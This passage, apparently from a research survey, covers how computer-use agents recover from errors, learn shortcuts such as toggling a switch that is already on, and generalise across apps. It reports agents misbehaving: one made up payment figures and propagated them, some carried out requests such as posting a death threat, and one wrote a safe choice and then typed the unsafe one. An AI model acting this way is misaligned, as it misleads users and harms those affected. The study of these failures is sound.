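Zhao and colleagues built WorldGUI-Agent, which checks before each step of its plan whether the step is still needed. Removing this check lowered the success rate of the GPT-4o version from 26.0% to 19.8%. Some failures therefore seem to come from carrying out a plan without checking whether it still fits the screen.

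### Tasks that start from a mistake

A more direct test starts agents from real errors. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, identified the decisive wrong action in each failed OSWorld attempt and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. They then replayed each attempt to a point up to five steps past the error and let an agent take over, with the earlier steps as its history. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. OpenCUA-32B's completion rate fell from 37.2% to 25.9%.

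To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and then repair it, and the repair takes the same clicking skills as any other work. GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the errors, both on its own and when paired with a separate grounding model. But five steps after the error, it completed only 11.2% of tasks alone, compared with 29.1% with the grounding model.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to attempts averaging about 60 steps. Its benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, uses 619 failures by six models and starts agents up to 25 steps after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 23.7% of these states and GPT-5.5 from 21.7%. These rates are low partly because the benchmark includes a failure only if the model failed all three attempts at that task. From a clean start, GPT-5.5 completes 85.0% of the full set of tasks.

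Wrong clicks and similar slips caused only 19% of the failures. In the others, the agent misread the screen, planned badly, stopped too early or ran out of steps. In one case, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped the real payment records and made up the charges at step 14. It saved the invented figures in a memo and then, 50 steps later, put them in a draft post in another application, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

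The researchers gave agents hints to find out which step of recovery fails. The three strongest models recovered from 18.0% of states without hints, 24.3% when told that an error existed, and 36.8% when told its location and type. Finding the error is therefore a large part of the problem, but the models still failed to recover from nearly two thirds of the states when given its location and type.

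The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and none recovered when it took control 25 steps after the error. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to the loss of the screenshot that showed the mistake. That is plausible, but the three strongest models contributed only 19 cases at 25 steps. They had recovered in only 3 of 30 cases at 20 steps, so 0 of 19 could easily be chance.

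Another possibility is that agents can retrace their steps but rarely try. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed agents off course and checked whether they returned to an earlier state. They counted a return only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of a successful recording from there still completed the task. EvoCUA-32B, an open model with extensive computer-use training, returned unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases on average. When the researchers asked agents to return to a given screen, the average rate across agents rose by about 18 percentage points. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, and specialised open models the least.

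Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings that only move forward may weaken an agent's ability to go back. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess. An agent also doesn't always need to go back. For example, it could save the document in Photos and then move it to Projects, which would complete the task but count as a failure to return.

### Training on recoveries

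If missing examples are the problem, adding them to the training data should help. Bu and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of 100,000 examples.

| Training data | Success after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% corrections of people's errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, with 10% corrections of agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
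| Agents' own work, with 10% corrections of agents' errors | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Corrections of people's errors barely helped, while the same number of corrections of agents' errors nearly doubled success after a mistake. This loosely fits the theory behind DAgger, in which corrections are useful on the states that the agent itself reaches. The fit is only loose because the errors came from three other agents, not the model being trained. With 30% corrections, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, below the result with none, apparently because too many corrections teach an agent to second-guess work that is going well.

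Hu and colleagues compared training on recoveries from failure with training on more clean demonstrations. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, completed 9.2% of the long tasks from a clean start and recovered from 0.35% of its own failures (2 of 571). After training on clean demonstrations, it completed 13.8% of the tasks but still recovered from only 0.35% of its failures. After training on 8,577 recoveries, it completed 24.5% and recovered from 10.3%. The training tasks came from OSWorld and the test tasks from a different benchmark, so the model had not simply memorised particular repairs.

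Better general skill may explain part of that gain in recovery. The test states came from the weak starting model's failures, which probably include many fairly easy tasks that a better agent could finish anyway. But clean demonstrations also improved general skill without improving recovery. The recovery-trained model still never succeeded when it took control 20 or more steps after an error.

The closest modern test of DAgger comes from coding agents, which work through text commands instead of a screen. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a small student model and a stronger teacher take turns acting within each attempt, and recorded the teacher's preferred action at every step. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the smaller of the two students tested solved 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation. The larger solved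 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

They also measured the drift directly by comparing the smaller student's choices with the teacher's in states the student had reached by itself. Under ordinary imitation, which trains the student on the teacher's states, the divergence first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10. With more training it rose again to 0.126, as the theory predicts. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

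In other methods, the teacher finishes an attempt that the student started. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the teacher takes over partway through the attempt. *ReTerm* (2026) restores the states in which a command-line agent failed and trains the agent on a stronger model's recoveries from them.

### What online reinforcement learning repairs

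An agent trained with online reinforcement learning reaches these states without a teacher, because it makes its own mistakes in live software. But a single reward for the whole attempt reinforces the wrong click on Photos along with the recovery from it.

In *ComputerSD*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed the shared reward by adding a second model that compares the screens before and after each action and judges whether the action helped. They trained two agents on OSWorld, holding out its Chrome and multi-application tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success in the trained categories by 7.7 and 4.9 points, but lowered it by 1.4 points in the held-out categories for both agents. That drop is only about two of the 139 held-out tasks, so it more likely reflects a lack of transfer than harm. With feedback on each action, success on the held-out tasks rose 4.5 and 3.8 points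 above the starting models. At least some of the missing transfer therefore came from the shared reward, not only from the choice of training software.

Better feedback still applies only to screens that the agent reaches during training. Practice in one office suite can teach an agent to leave the wrong folder by clicking an arrow at the top of the dialog. A phone's file picker may have no such arrow and hide the folder list behind an unlabelled icon. The agent could make more errors there and have no practised way to undo them. DAgger has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only the states that an agent reaches in the software where it trained.

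## Shortcuts and fixed routines in learned policies

An agent can also fail without making an earlier mistake, because the rule it learned in training was slightly wrong. Suppose a user says "turn on my 6:00 PM alarm" and the alarm is already on. The agent should leave it alone, but an agent that has learned "find the switch and tap it" will turn the alarm off.

That rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that succeeds in training without tracking what the task requires. People seldom ask for a setting they already have, so in most recordings of such tasks the switch probably starts in the wrong position and tapping it is correct.

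### Why training can favour the wrong rule

The intended rule is to tap the switch only if it is in the wrong position. When it is in the wrong position, the shortcut of tapping without checking produces the same tap and earns the same reward. If the switch starts in the wrong position in every training task, more training on those tasks cannot favour the intended rule over the shortcut.

More generally, if two rules act differently on a share d of the training tasks and each task's reward lies between 0 and 1, their average rewards differ by at most d. For example, if one switch in 50 is already in the right position, an agent that always taps still succeeds on 98% of the tasks.

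The exceptions may also have a disproportionately small effect on training, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If an agent needlessly taps an already correct switch in 99% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight will fail entirely and provide no signal, even though this is the only kind of task that could correct the habit.

When the training data fit two rules equally well, the model learns the easier one. The rule of tapping a switch every time only requires finding the switch. The intended rule, tapping only when the setting needs to change, also requires reading the switch's position, which may show only as a small change of colour.

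### The moved coin in CoinRun

The clearest demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The obstacles varied from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

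The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability. The reward was correct throughout, so a better verifier would not have helped.

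A success rate can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs to the right will touch some coins on the way. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent used to gauge how many coins an agent collects in passing.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the training system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had apparently learned different shortcuts from the same coins.

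Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues' agent had to find cheese that was always near the top right corner, and it kept relying on that location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. The amount of variation needed seems to depend on the task.

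The CoinRun agent had much less information about its task than a computer-use agent has. It learned from images and rewards alone, with no instruction to collect the coin. A language model receives an instruction and has learned from pretraining what "turn on" means. It also practises many different tasks, so a rule as crude as "run to the right" would seldom earn a reward. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn an unintended rule even with a correct reward and thousands of varied levels, but not how often language-model agents learn shortcuts.

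### Switches that are already in the right position

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, tested phone agents on almost exactly the alarm example. They collected 40,918 screenshots that each contain a switch or checkbox, and paired each with an instruction to turn the setting on and another to turn it off. One instruction always requires a click, while the other already matches the screen, so the agent should declare the task complete. Each test is a single decision, so errors cannot build up over several steps.

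All nine agents were biased towards clicking. They wrongly declared the task complete less than 4% of the time when a click was necessary, but clicked somewhere on the screen in 21% to 64% of cases when the setting was already right. GPT-5 did so in 36% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60%.

Many of these clicks missed the switch and so would have done no harm. OS-Atlas-7B, the worst of the nine, hit the switch in 28.7% of the cases where it should have left it alone, and GPT-5 did so in only 3.0%. But GPT-5 hit the right switch in only 15.3% of the cases where it should have, so its low figure is probably due more to inaccurate clicking than to recognizing when not to click.

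An agent might click a switch needlessly out of habit or because it misread the switch's position. One of the study's additional tests helps separate these causes by including the true position in the prompt. An agent that had only misread the switch should then stop clicking. The table shows how often agents clicked when the setting was already right.

| Agent | Ordinary prompt | Told the true position | Told to check the position first | After training to check |
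|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 61.7% | 49.6% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 3.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 28.2% | 23.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 7.7% | 19.7% | not trained |

Qwen-2-VL-72B, a large general-purpose model, made almost two thirds fewer needless clicks when the prompt gave the position, so misreading probably caused most of its errors. OS-Atlas and AgentCPM, small models trained to operate screens, hardly changed. They could be following a fixed routine of clicking, or unusual additions to a prompt could have little effect on them, perhaps because their training prompts all looked alike.

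The last column shows results for agents that Wu and colleagues trained to write down the switch's current position, then the position the user wants, and to click only if the two differ. Needless clicks almost disappeared, but the agents missed slightly more of the necessary ones. When a click was needed, OS-Atlas wrongly declared the task complete 4.2% of the time, up from 1.3%.

Most of the drop in needless clicks seems to come from the examples themselves. Half of them showed a switch that needed no click, so always clicking would have been wrong half the time. When the researchers trained OS-Atlas on the same examples without the step of writing down the switch's current position, its rate of needless clicks still fell from 64.1% to 16.0%. Including that step lowered it to 3.5%.

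Two language models labelled the switches, and a manual check of 200 labels found that only 91% gave the right position. An agent that read every switch perfectly would therefore disagree with about 9% of the labels, and the benchmark would count its correct clicks as needless. The trained agents' rates of needless clicks are well below 9%, so they have probably learned some of the labelling mistakes. Qwen-2-VL-72B was also one of the two labellers, which may make its own scores look better than they should. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the fall from 64% to 3.5%.

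Results were less uniform in a small live test of 20 tasks on an emulated phone. OS-Atlas completed 2 tasks before the training and 11 after it, while UI-TARS went from 7 to 8. Only four tasks began with the setting already correct, so these results mostly concern ordinary use of switches. In one of those four, OS-Atlas without the training was told to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, and then kept toggling it until it failed the task.

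The study shows that agents are biased towards clicking and that balanced examples remove the bias. It doesn't measure how often switches started in the wrong position in the agents' original training data, so the origin of the bias is still a guess. All the agents are at least a year old, and current models may read switches much better.

### Requests that an agent should question

A broader routine is to do whatever the user asks. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for OSWorld's Linux desktop. In a third of them, the problem appears only in context, as when the user asks the agent to post the text of a file that turns out to contain a death threat. Another third leave out something important, such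 as how much money to send to a friend. The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as cropping an image to a negative size.

A language model judged whether each attempt showed this behaviour. On average across nine models, 80.8% of attempts did, and in 41.3% the agent completed the undesired action. The most effective prompt told agents to pause before every step and reflect on the context and their past actions. It lowered these averages to 61.4% and 27.3%.

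The prompt's effect varied widely by model. The rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1, but rose from 84.4% to 88.8% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Claude and GPT-4.1 could evidently detect many of these problems but didn't normally check for them, as one would expect if they were following a routine. Qwen may not have been able to detect them at all.

One pattern Shayegani and colleagues found in the attempts is an "execution-first bias", in which the agent thinks about how to perform the next action but not about whether to perform it. After GPT-4.1 opened the file with the threat, it reasoned about where to click and which keyboard shortcuts would copy the text. The researchers don't report how often this bias occurred, but they did check by hand how often GPT-4.1 recognised that something was wrong. In 67 of its 76 blind attempts it never did, and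 in the other nine it recognised the problem and went ahead anyway.

This is only limited evidence about generalisation. The researchers dropped candidate tasks that didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 80.8% is weak evidence of how often it occurs with ordinary requests. The judge was also stricter than people on contradictory tasks, because it counted some agents as showing the behaviour even though they noticed the problem after starting and stopped. Most importantly, the study doesn't compare familiar software with unfamiliar software.

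The tasks do resemble the switch that is already on, because each request looks ordinary but calls for a different response. If nearly all of an agent's training tasks were worth carrying out as written, it may not have learned to check whether a request is sound. Testing this explanation would require training agents on different proportions of sound and faulty requests.

### Recognising what an action changed

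An agent that follows a routine may still do well if it notices when an action hasn't had the expected effect. *Desktop-Delta Bench* tests part of this ability with recordings of people working on a Linux desktop. In 1,550 cases, a model sees the screen just before and after one action and has to work out what the action was. In another 463, it has to put three screenshots in the right order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to pick it out without knowing it is there.

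The models recognised clicks well but other actions less well. The best F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 being perfect) was 0.96 for clicks, 0.76 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model named the exact key combination more than 46.4% of the time. Some of these cases are hard for any observer, because a command such as Ctrl+S may change very little on the screen. Pillai and colleagues had reviewers remove every case that didn't have exactly one defensible answer, but this doesn't show how well people would do on the remaining cases.

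Putting screenshots in order was harder. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% right when all three screenshots came from the same recording. When one came from a different recording, Claude Opus 4.8, with high reasoning effort and a description of the task, identified it in 97.1% of cases but also ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4%. So when it found the stray screenshot, it ordered the other two correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

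Two of the eight models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, also tended to repeat the order in which the screenshots appeared. The benchmark shuffles the screenshots, so a model guessing among the six possible orders should repeat the order shown in about one in six of its wrong answers. These two models did so in 38% to 46% of theirs. Without the shuffling, this shortcut would have been mistaken for skill whenever the screenshots appeared in the right order.

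Agents with similar scores on OSWorld-Verified can differ widely on this test. Pillai and colleagues list OSWorld-Verified scores of 80.4% for Holo-3.1 and 82.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the screenshots came from a single recording, Holo-3.1 ordered them correctly in at most 32% of cases and Claude in up to 57%. Holo-3.1 may therefore complete desktop tasks with a weaker grasp of how the screen changes, relying more on practised sequences. Alternatively, it may have scored lower because it is a specialised model and the test looks nothing like its usual work.

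The benchmark also tests live agents only indirectly. A live agent knows which action it just issued and only has to check the result, but in the benchmark it has to infer the action from screenshots. The three screenshots in the ordering test can be minutes apart, with many unseen actions between them. A poor score shows a weakness that could keep an agent from noticing that a routine has failed, but it doesn't show that the agent follows fixed routines.

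### Telling a routine from a misread screen

When an agent taps an alarm that is already on, we can't tell why from the tap alone. The agent may tap switches out of habit, or it may have misread this one as off. It may also have read the switch correctly but not known that a tap would turn it off, perhaps because it expected the tap to open the alarm's settings. The agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain its actions either. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' examples, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then typed the insecure one.

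A large drop in success after a change of software is just as ambiguous. UI Voyager-4B, which trained on AndroidWorld's tasks, lost 25.3 points on them when Tran and colleagues changed only the app. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, lost even more, so the drop alone doesn't show that UI Voyager-4B had memorised the tasks.

Small, deliberate changes to the task can do more to separate the explanations, because each explanation predicts a different response.

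| Change to the alarm task | Habit of tapping | Misread switch | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separately whether the alarm is on | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| State in the prompt that it is on | Still taps | Stops | Still taps |
| Make the switch larger and label it "On" | Still taps | Stops | Still taps |
| Explain that a tap will turn it off | Still taps | Still taps | Stops |

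These predictions assume that an agent has only one fault, but a real agent may have several. The explanation in the last row would also help an agent that usually acts out of habit but can be prompted to stop and think. The tests are therefore most useful when they are combined and repeated over many switches. The success of Gao's instruction file for web components, for example, suggests missing knowledge.

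When Wang and colleagues displayed web pages at a smaller size, models sometimes clicked where the target had been at the original size. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised the position. If the smaller pages were merely harder to read, the wrong clicks should scatter in many directions around the target instead of favouring the old position.

However, a model might click on the old spot for another reason, such as a similar button that is now there. To control for this, a researcher could count how often a model clicks on that spot when the page never had the target there, much as Langosco and colleagues counted how often a CoinRun agent would run into a coin it could not see. Only clicks beyond that number would be evidence of memory.

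None of these tests shows where a habit came from. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of switch tasks, with every switch starting in the wrong position for one copy and half starting in the right position for the other. If only the first copy then tapped alarms that were already on, the training data must have caused the habit. Wu and colleagues trained an agent on balanced examples, but they didn't compare it with an agent given the same amount of extra training on switches that all need a tap.

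## What training on few environments teaches

A training environment here means the software in which an agent practises, together with its tasks and verifiers. A training task can correct a bad habit only if the habit makes the agent fail the task. An agent that practises in only a few programs encounters few tasks that expose its bad habits, so it may learn rules that work only in those programs. Games are the easiest place to measure how many environments an agent needs, because a computer can generate unlimited new levels.

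### From 100 levels to 16,000

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test in CoinRun, the game where an agent must reach a coin at the far right of each level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often.

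| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 points |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points |

After training on 100 levels, the agent almost never failed those levels, but it failed a third of the levels it had not practised. Its score on the training levels did not reveal this problem, because that score is nearly the same in every row of the table.

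The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game that required memory, agents with 16,000 training levels still had a gap of about 12 points, which disappeared only at around 128,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the CoinRun gap without adding levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any standard method they tried for discouraging memorisation.

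New CoinRun levels are most like new instances of a familiar task template. An agent can't learn from extra levels about something that is the same in all of them. This is why agents trained on 100,000 levels still ran past the coin when later researchers moved it. Similarly, an agent that practises setting thousands of different alarm times in one clock app doesn't learn what other clock apps look like.

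### How GRPO trains a phone agent

Gu and colleagues extended this kind of test to phones by training a seven-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. The agent attempts each task eight times, taking at most 20 actions per attempt. Every action in an attempt receives the same value, A, which compares that attempt's reward with the rewards of all eight.

For each action, the algorithm then computes a ratio ρ, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. It adjusts the model's weights to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) over all actions. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε.

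Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that the agent tapped the plus sign with probability 0.30 in a successful attempt, where A is +1.7. Raising that probability improves the average until it reaches 0.36, when ρ is 1.2. Beyond that point the term stays flat, so these eight attempts give no reason to go further. If the tap belonged to a failed attempt, with A at −0.6, the algorithm would have no reason to push its probability below 0.24. These limits stop a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the agent too much. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. (A model writes each action as several pieces of text, so in practice the algorithm computes a ratio for each piece.)

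The agent earns credit only on the training tasks, so a successful tap earns the same credit whether the agent understands what a plus sign means or has memorised where one app puts its button.

Practice is also slow, which is one reason researchers train on so few apps. Gu and colleagues found that running the attempts took far longer than updating the model, even though using 16 emulated phones in parallel made collection almost seven times faster.

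### New instances, new templates and new apps

Gu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three splits of AndroidWorld, with 500 updates each. The last column shows how much success on the test tasks rose compared with the starting model.

| New at test | Training set | Test set | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,149 instances of 78 templates in 17 apps | 234 instances of the same templates | 21.8 points |
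| Templates | 836 instances of 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 instances of 18 new templates in the same apps | 15.7 points |
| Apps | 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 instances of 16 templates in five new apps | 8.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gain for new instances, 26.1 points, alongside the same figures for templates and apps. That gain comes from a longer run of about 2,000 updates, which raised success from 23.0% to 49.1% with a curriculum that started with easy tasks and added harder ones later. The test for this run also covered all 116 AndroidWorld templates, including 38 left out of training, so the fair comparison with 8.3 points is 21.8 points. The curriculum's benefit is uncertain, because a run without it reached 45.1% and the curriculum result had a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

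Some of the improvement probably has little to do with knowing particular apps. Gu and colleagues added an "answer" action so the agent could report information it had looked up, and its success rate on look-up tasks started at zero. Learning to use that action would raise the score in any app.

The 8.3-point gain in new apps amounts to four of the 48 test instances, so it could be partly chance. Even if four instances went from failure to success and none went the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. The sample is also uneven, with half of the test instances coming from a single recipe app. Learning one more template, with its three instances, would add 6.3 points.

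A second algorithm, PPO, gave gains of 17.1 points for instances, 15.7 for templates and 8.3 for new apps. The smaller gain for new apps therefore does not depend on GRPO, but the difference between instances and templates almost disappears with PPO. PPO was tested on the same five apps, so an unlucky choice of apps could still explain the smaller gain.

The training curves are more convincing than the final gains. Success on the training tasks rose throughout, while success on new templates and new apps levelled off early. The later updates evidently helped mainly with the tasks the agent was practising.

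Some skills carried over to new tasks. After training, the agent could delete a recipe from a list, a task from a template it had not seen. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a training template in which the agent had to search for a food by name, since both require finding the right item among similar ones.

### Eight practice tasks in each new app

Gu and colleagues tested whether the new apps were simply too hard for a model of this size, in which case practice in them should not have helped much. They gave the agent eight practice tasks in each of the five apps and 50 more updates. When they trained a separate copy for each app, success rose by 10.4 points, or five of the 48 instances. A single copy trained on all five apps gained only about 4 points, or two instances.

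Fifty updates on each new app helped about as much as 500 updates on other apps. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from a lack of practice rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

However, the practice tasks used the same templates as the test tasks. In the clock app, for example, the agent practised on eight instances of one template and was then tested on three more. The result shows that an agent can quickly learn a particular task in a new app, but not that it learns to use the rest of the app. The practice also relied on AndroidWorld's verifiers, which someone installing a new app would not have.

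### Practice on the Linux desktop

The closest desktop counterpart is Du and colleagues' comparison of ordinary GRPO with ComputerSD, which adds feedback after each action. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 222 OSWorld-Verified tasks, then tested them on the 139 held-out tasks and on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks.

| Model and training | The 222 training tasks | The 139 held-out tasks | Windows |
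|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| After GRPO | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| After ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, before training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| After GRPO | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| After ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

The second column gives scores on the tasks the agents trained on. The overall benchmark score includes these tasks, so it is a misleading measure of general improvement. GRPO raised Qwen's overall score from 33.8% to 37.9%, but all of the gain came from tasks Qwen had practised.

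Both models already did worse on the held-out tasks before training, so the growth of the gap between the columns is more informative than its size. For Qwen, the gap grew from 17.5 to 26.6 points with GRPO but only to 20.0 with ComputerSD. For EvoCUA, it grew from 15.7 to 22.0 with GRPO and to 20.3 with ComputerSD. ComputerSD improved both groups of tasks but still helped most with the familiar ones.

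The Windows results are less consistent. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen's score by 4.1 points on Windows but not at all on the held-out Linux tasks, and it did not improve EvoCUA on either. Some Windows tasks may resemble the training tasks more closely than the held-out Linux tasks do, so a new operating system may not always be a bigger change for an agent than a new program.

ComputerSD also had help from a stronger model, Kimi K3, while GRPO did not. Kimi judged 34,188 actions from attempts at the training tasks and wrote advice about each, and Du and colleagues trained the feedback model on these examples. Some of the better transfer may come from Kimi's knowledge instead of a fairer division of credit among actions. But outside knowledge was not enough by itself. When the researchers replaced the live feedback with advice fixed before each attempt, Qwen's overall score was 35.0%, lower than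 with ordinary GRPO. Such advice can stop matching the screen as soon as the agent takes a different route.

### What makes a training environment useful

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which environments to choose when researchers can train an agent on only a few. They used four text-based environments: an online shop (WebShop), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, household chores (ALFWorld) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one environment at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments had no screenshots or clicks, so the results apply to computer-use agents only by analogy.

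The table covers the runs that began with supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the average change in success across the three environments the model did not practise in.

| Training environment | Average length of a description | Average length of an attempt | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 characters | 43.5 steps | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 characters | 44.0 steps | −3.7 points |
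| WebShop | 3,063 characters | 33.9 steps | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 characters | 42.0 steps | −6.7 points |

In these runs, reinforcement learning reduced the model's success in every environment it wasn't trained on, and the useful training environments were those that reduced it least.

Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to do better in new environments when their training environment gave them more information to read at each step and required more planning. They estimate the amount of information from the length of the description, and the amount of planning from the length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score high on planning and fairly high on information, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read. Four environments are too few to separate the effects of two properties, and training on SciWorld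 gave better results than training on Sokoban even though SciWorld scores slightly lower on both.

Realism did not predict the ranking. Success in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, but fell further, to 10.0%, after training on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms.

That comparison is not quite fair to ALFWorld, because the model had improved much more there (by 60.6 points) than in Sokoban (35.7 points). When Liu and colleagues kept training on Sokoban until the gain reached 68.4 points, success in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, about the same as after training on ALFWorld. So for this pair of environments, training on the realistic one still worked no better than training on the puzzle, even when the gains were similar.

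Changing one property directly gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. Success in the other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and did not change in one. The clearest gain came after training on WebShop, when success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra details and 17.0% without them. Even with the details, though, the model did worse in 14 of the 15 cases than it had before reinforcement learning.

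Supervised fine-tuning on data from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop helped a model keep its performance in those environments during later training, but made it lose more in Sokoban, which the data left out. After later training on Sokoban, the fine-tuned model's success rate in WebShop fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, while that of a model without fine-tuning fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But when both models were trained on WebShop, the fine-tuned model's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other's stayed at about 12.5%.

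Most of the ALFWorld and WebShop examples in that data were the model's own unfiltered attempts, including failures. Simply seeing how an environment responds may therefore help a model keep its skills in that environment.

Having the model write out its reasoning before each action also made a large difference in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, the prepared model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning was not always necessary in the training environment. In one pair of ALFWorld runs, the model succeeded on 77.0% of tasks without reasoning and 73.0% with it. This fits the idea that an agent can master familiar tasks with shortcuts that don't work elsewhere.

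Reasoning did not help everywhere, and success in Sokoban was often higher without it. Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off during both training and testing, so any drop in performance without it could come from worse habits learned in training or just from being unable to reason during the test.

### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems at first to generalise far better than supervised fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues' agent succeeded more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model it started from. Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) report a similar jump in *Succeed or Learn Slowly*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on AndroidControl, a collection of human demonstrations in 833 Android apps, and it completed 22.1% of 80 AndroidWorld tasks. After reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld, it completed 51.3%.

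But the second agent had made 15,000 practice attempts on the benchmark later used to test it, while almost all of AndroidWorld's apps were missing from the demonstrations. The 29-point difference therefore reflects both the change of method and practice in the test software. The choice of algorithm also mattered a great deal, as PPO reached only 28.3% with the same number of attempts.

The demonstrations left some gaps. Long presses made up only 0.2% of the actions in AndroidControl, but AndroidWorld often requires them, for instance to clear a text field. An agent can discover this by practicing in AndroidWorld. Practice did not help with the clipboard, which the agent had never used and did not figure out. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot teach an interaction that is missing from both the starting policy and the agent's exploration.

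Supervised fine-tuning seems to work much better when its examples cover more of the relevant software. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on about 11,600 successful attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro on emulated phones and in simulated commercial apps. They then used reinforcement learning on 512 tasks in their simulator, MobileGym++. Each cell gives the success rate before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

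| Benchmark | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym (same kind of simulator) | 9.4 / 35.9 / 38.3 | 37.1 / 48.4 / 51.2 |
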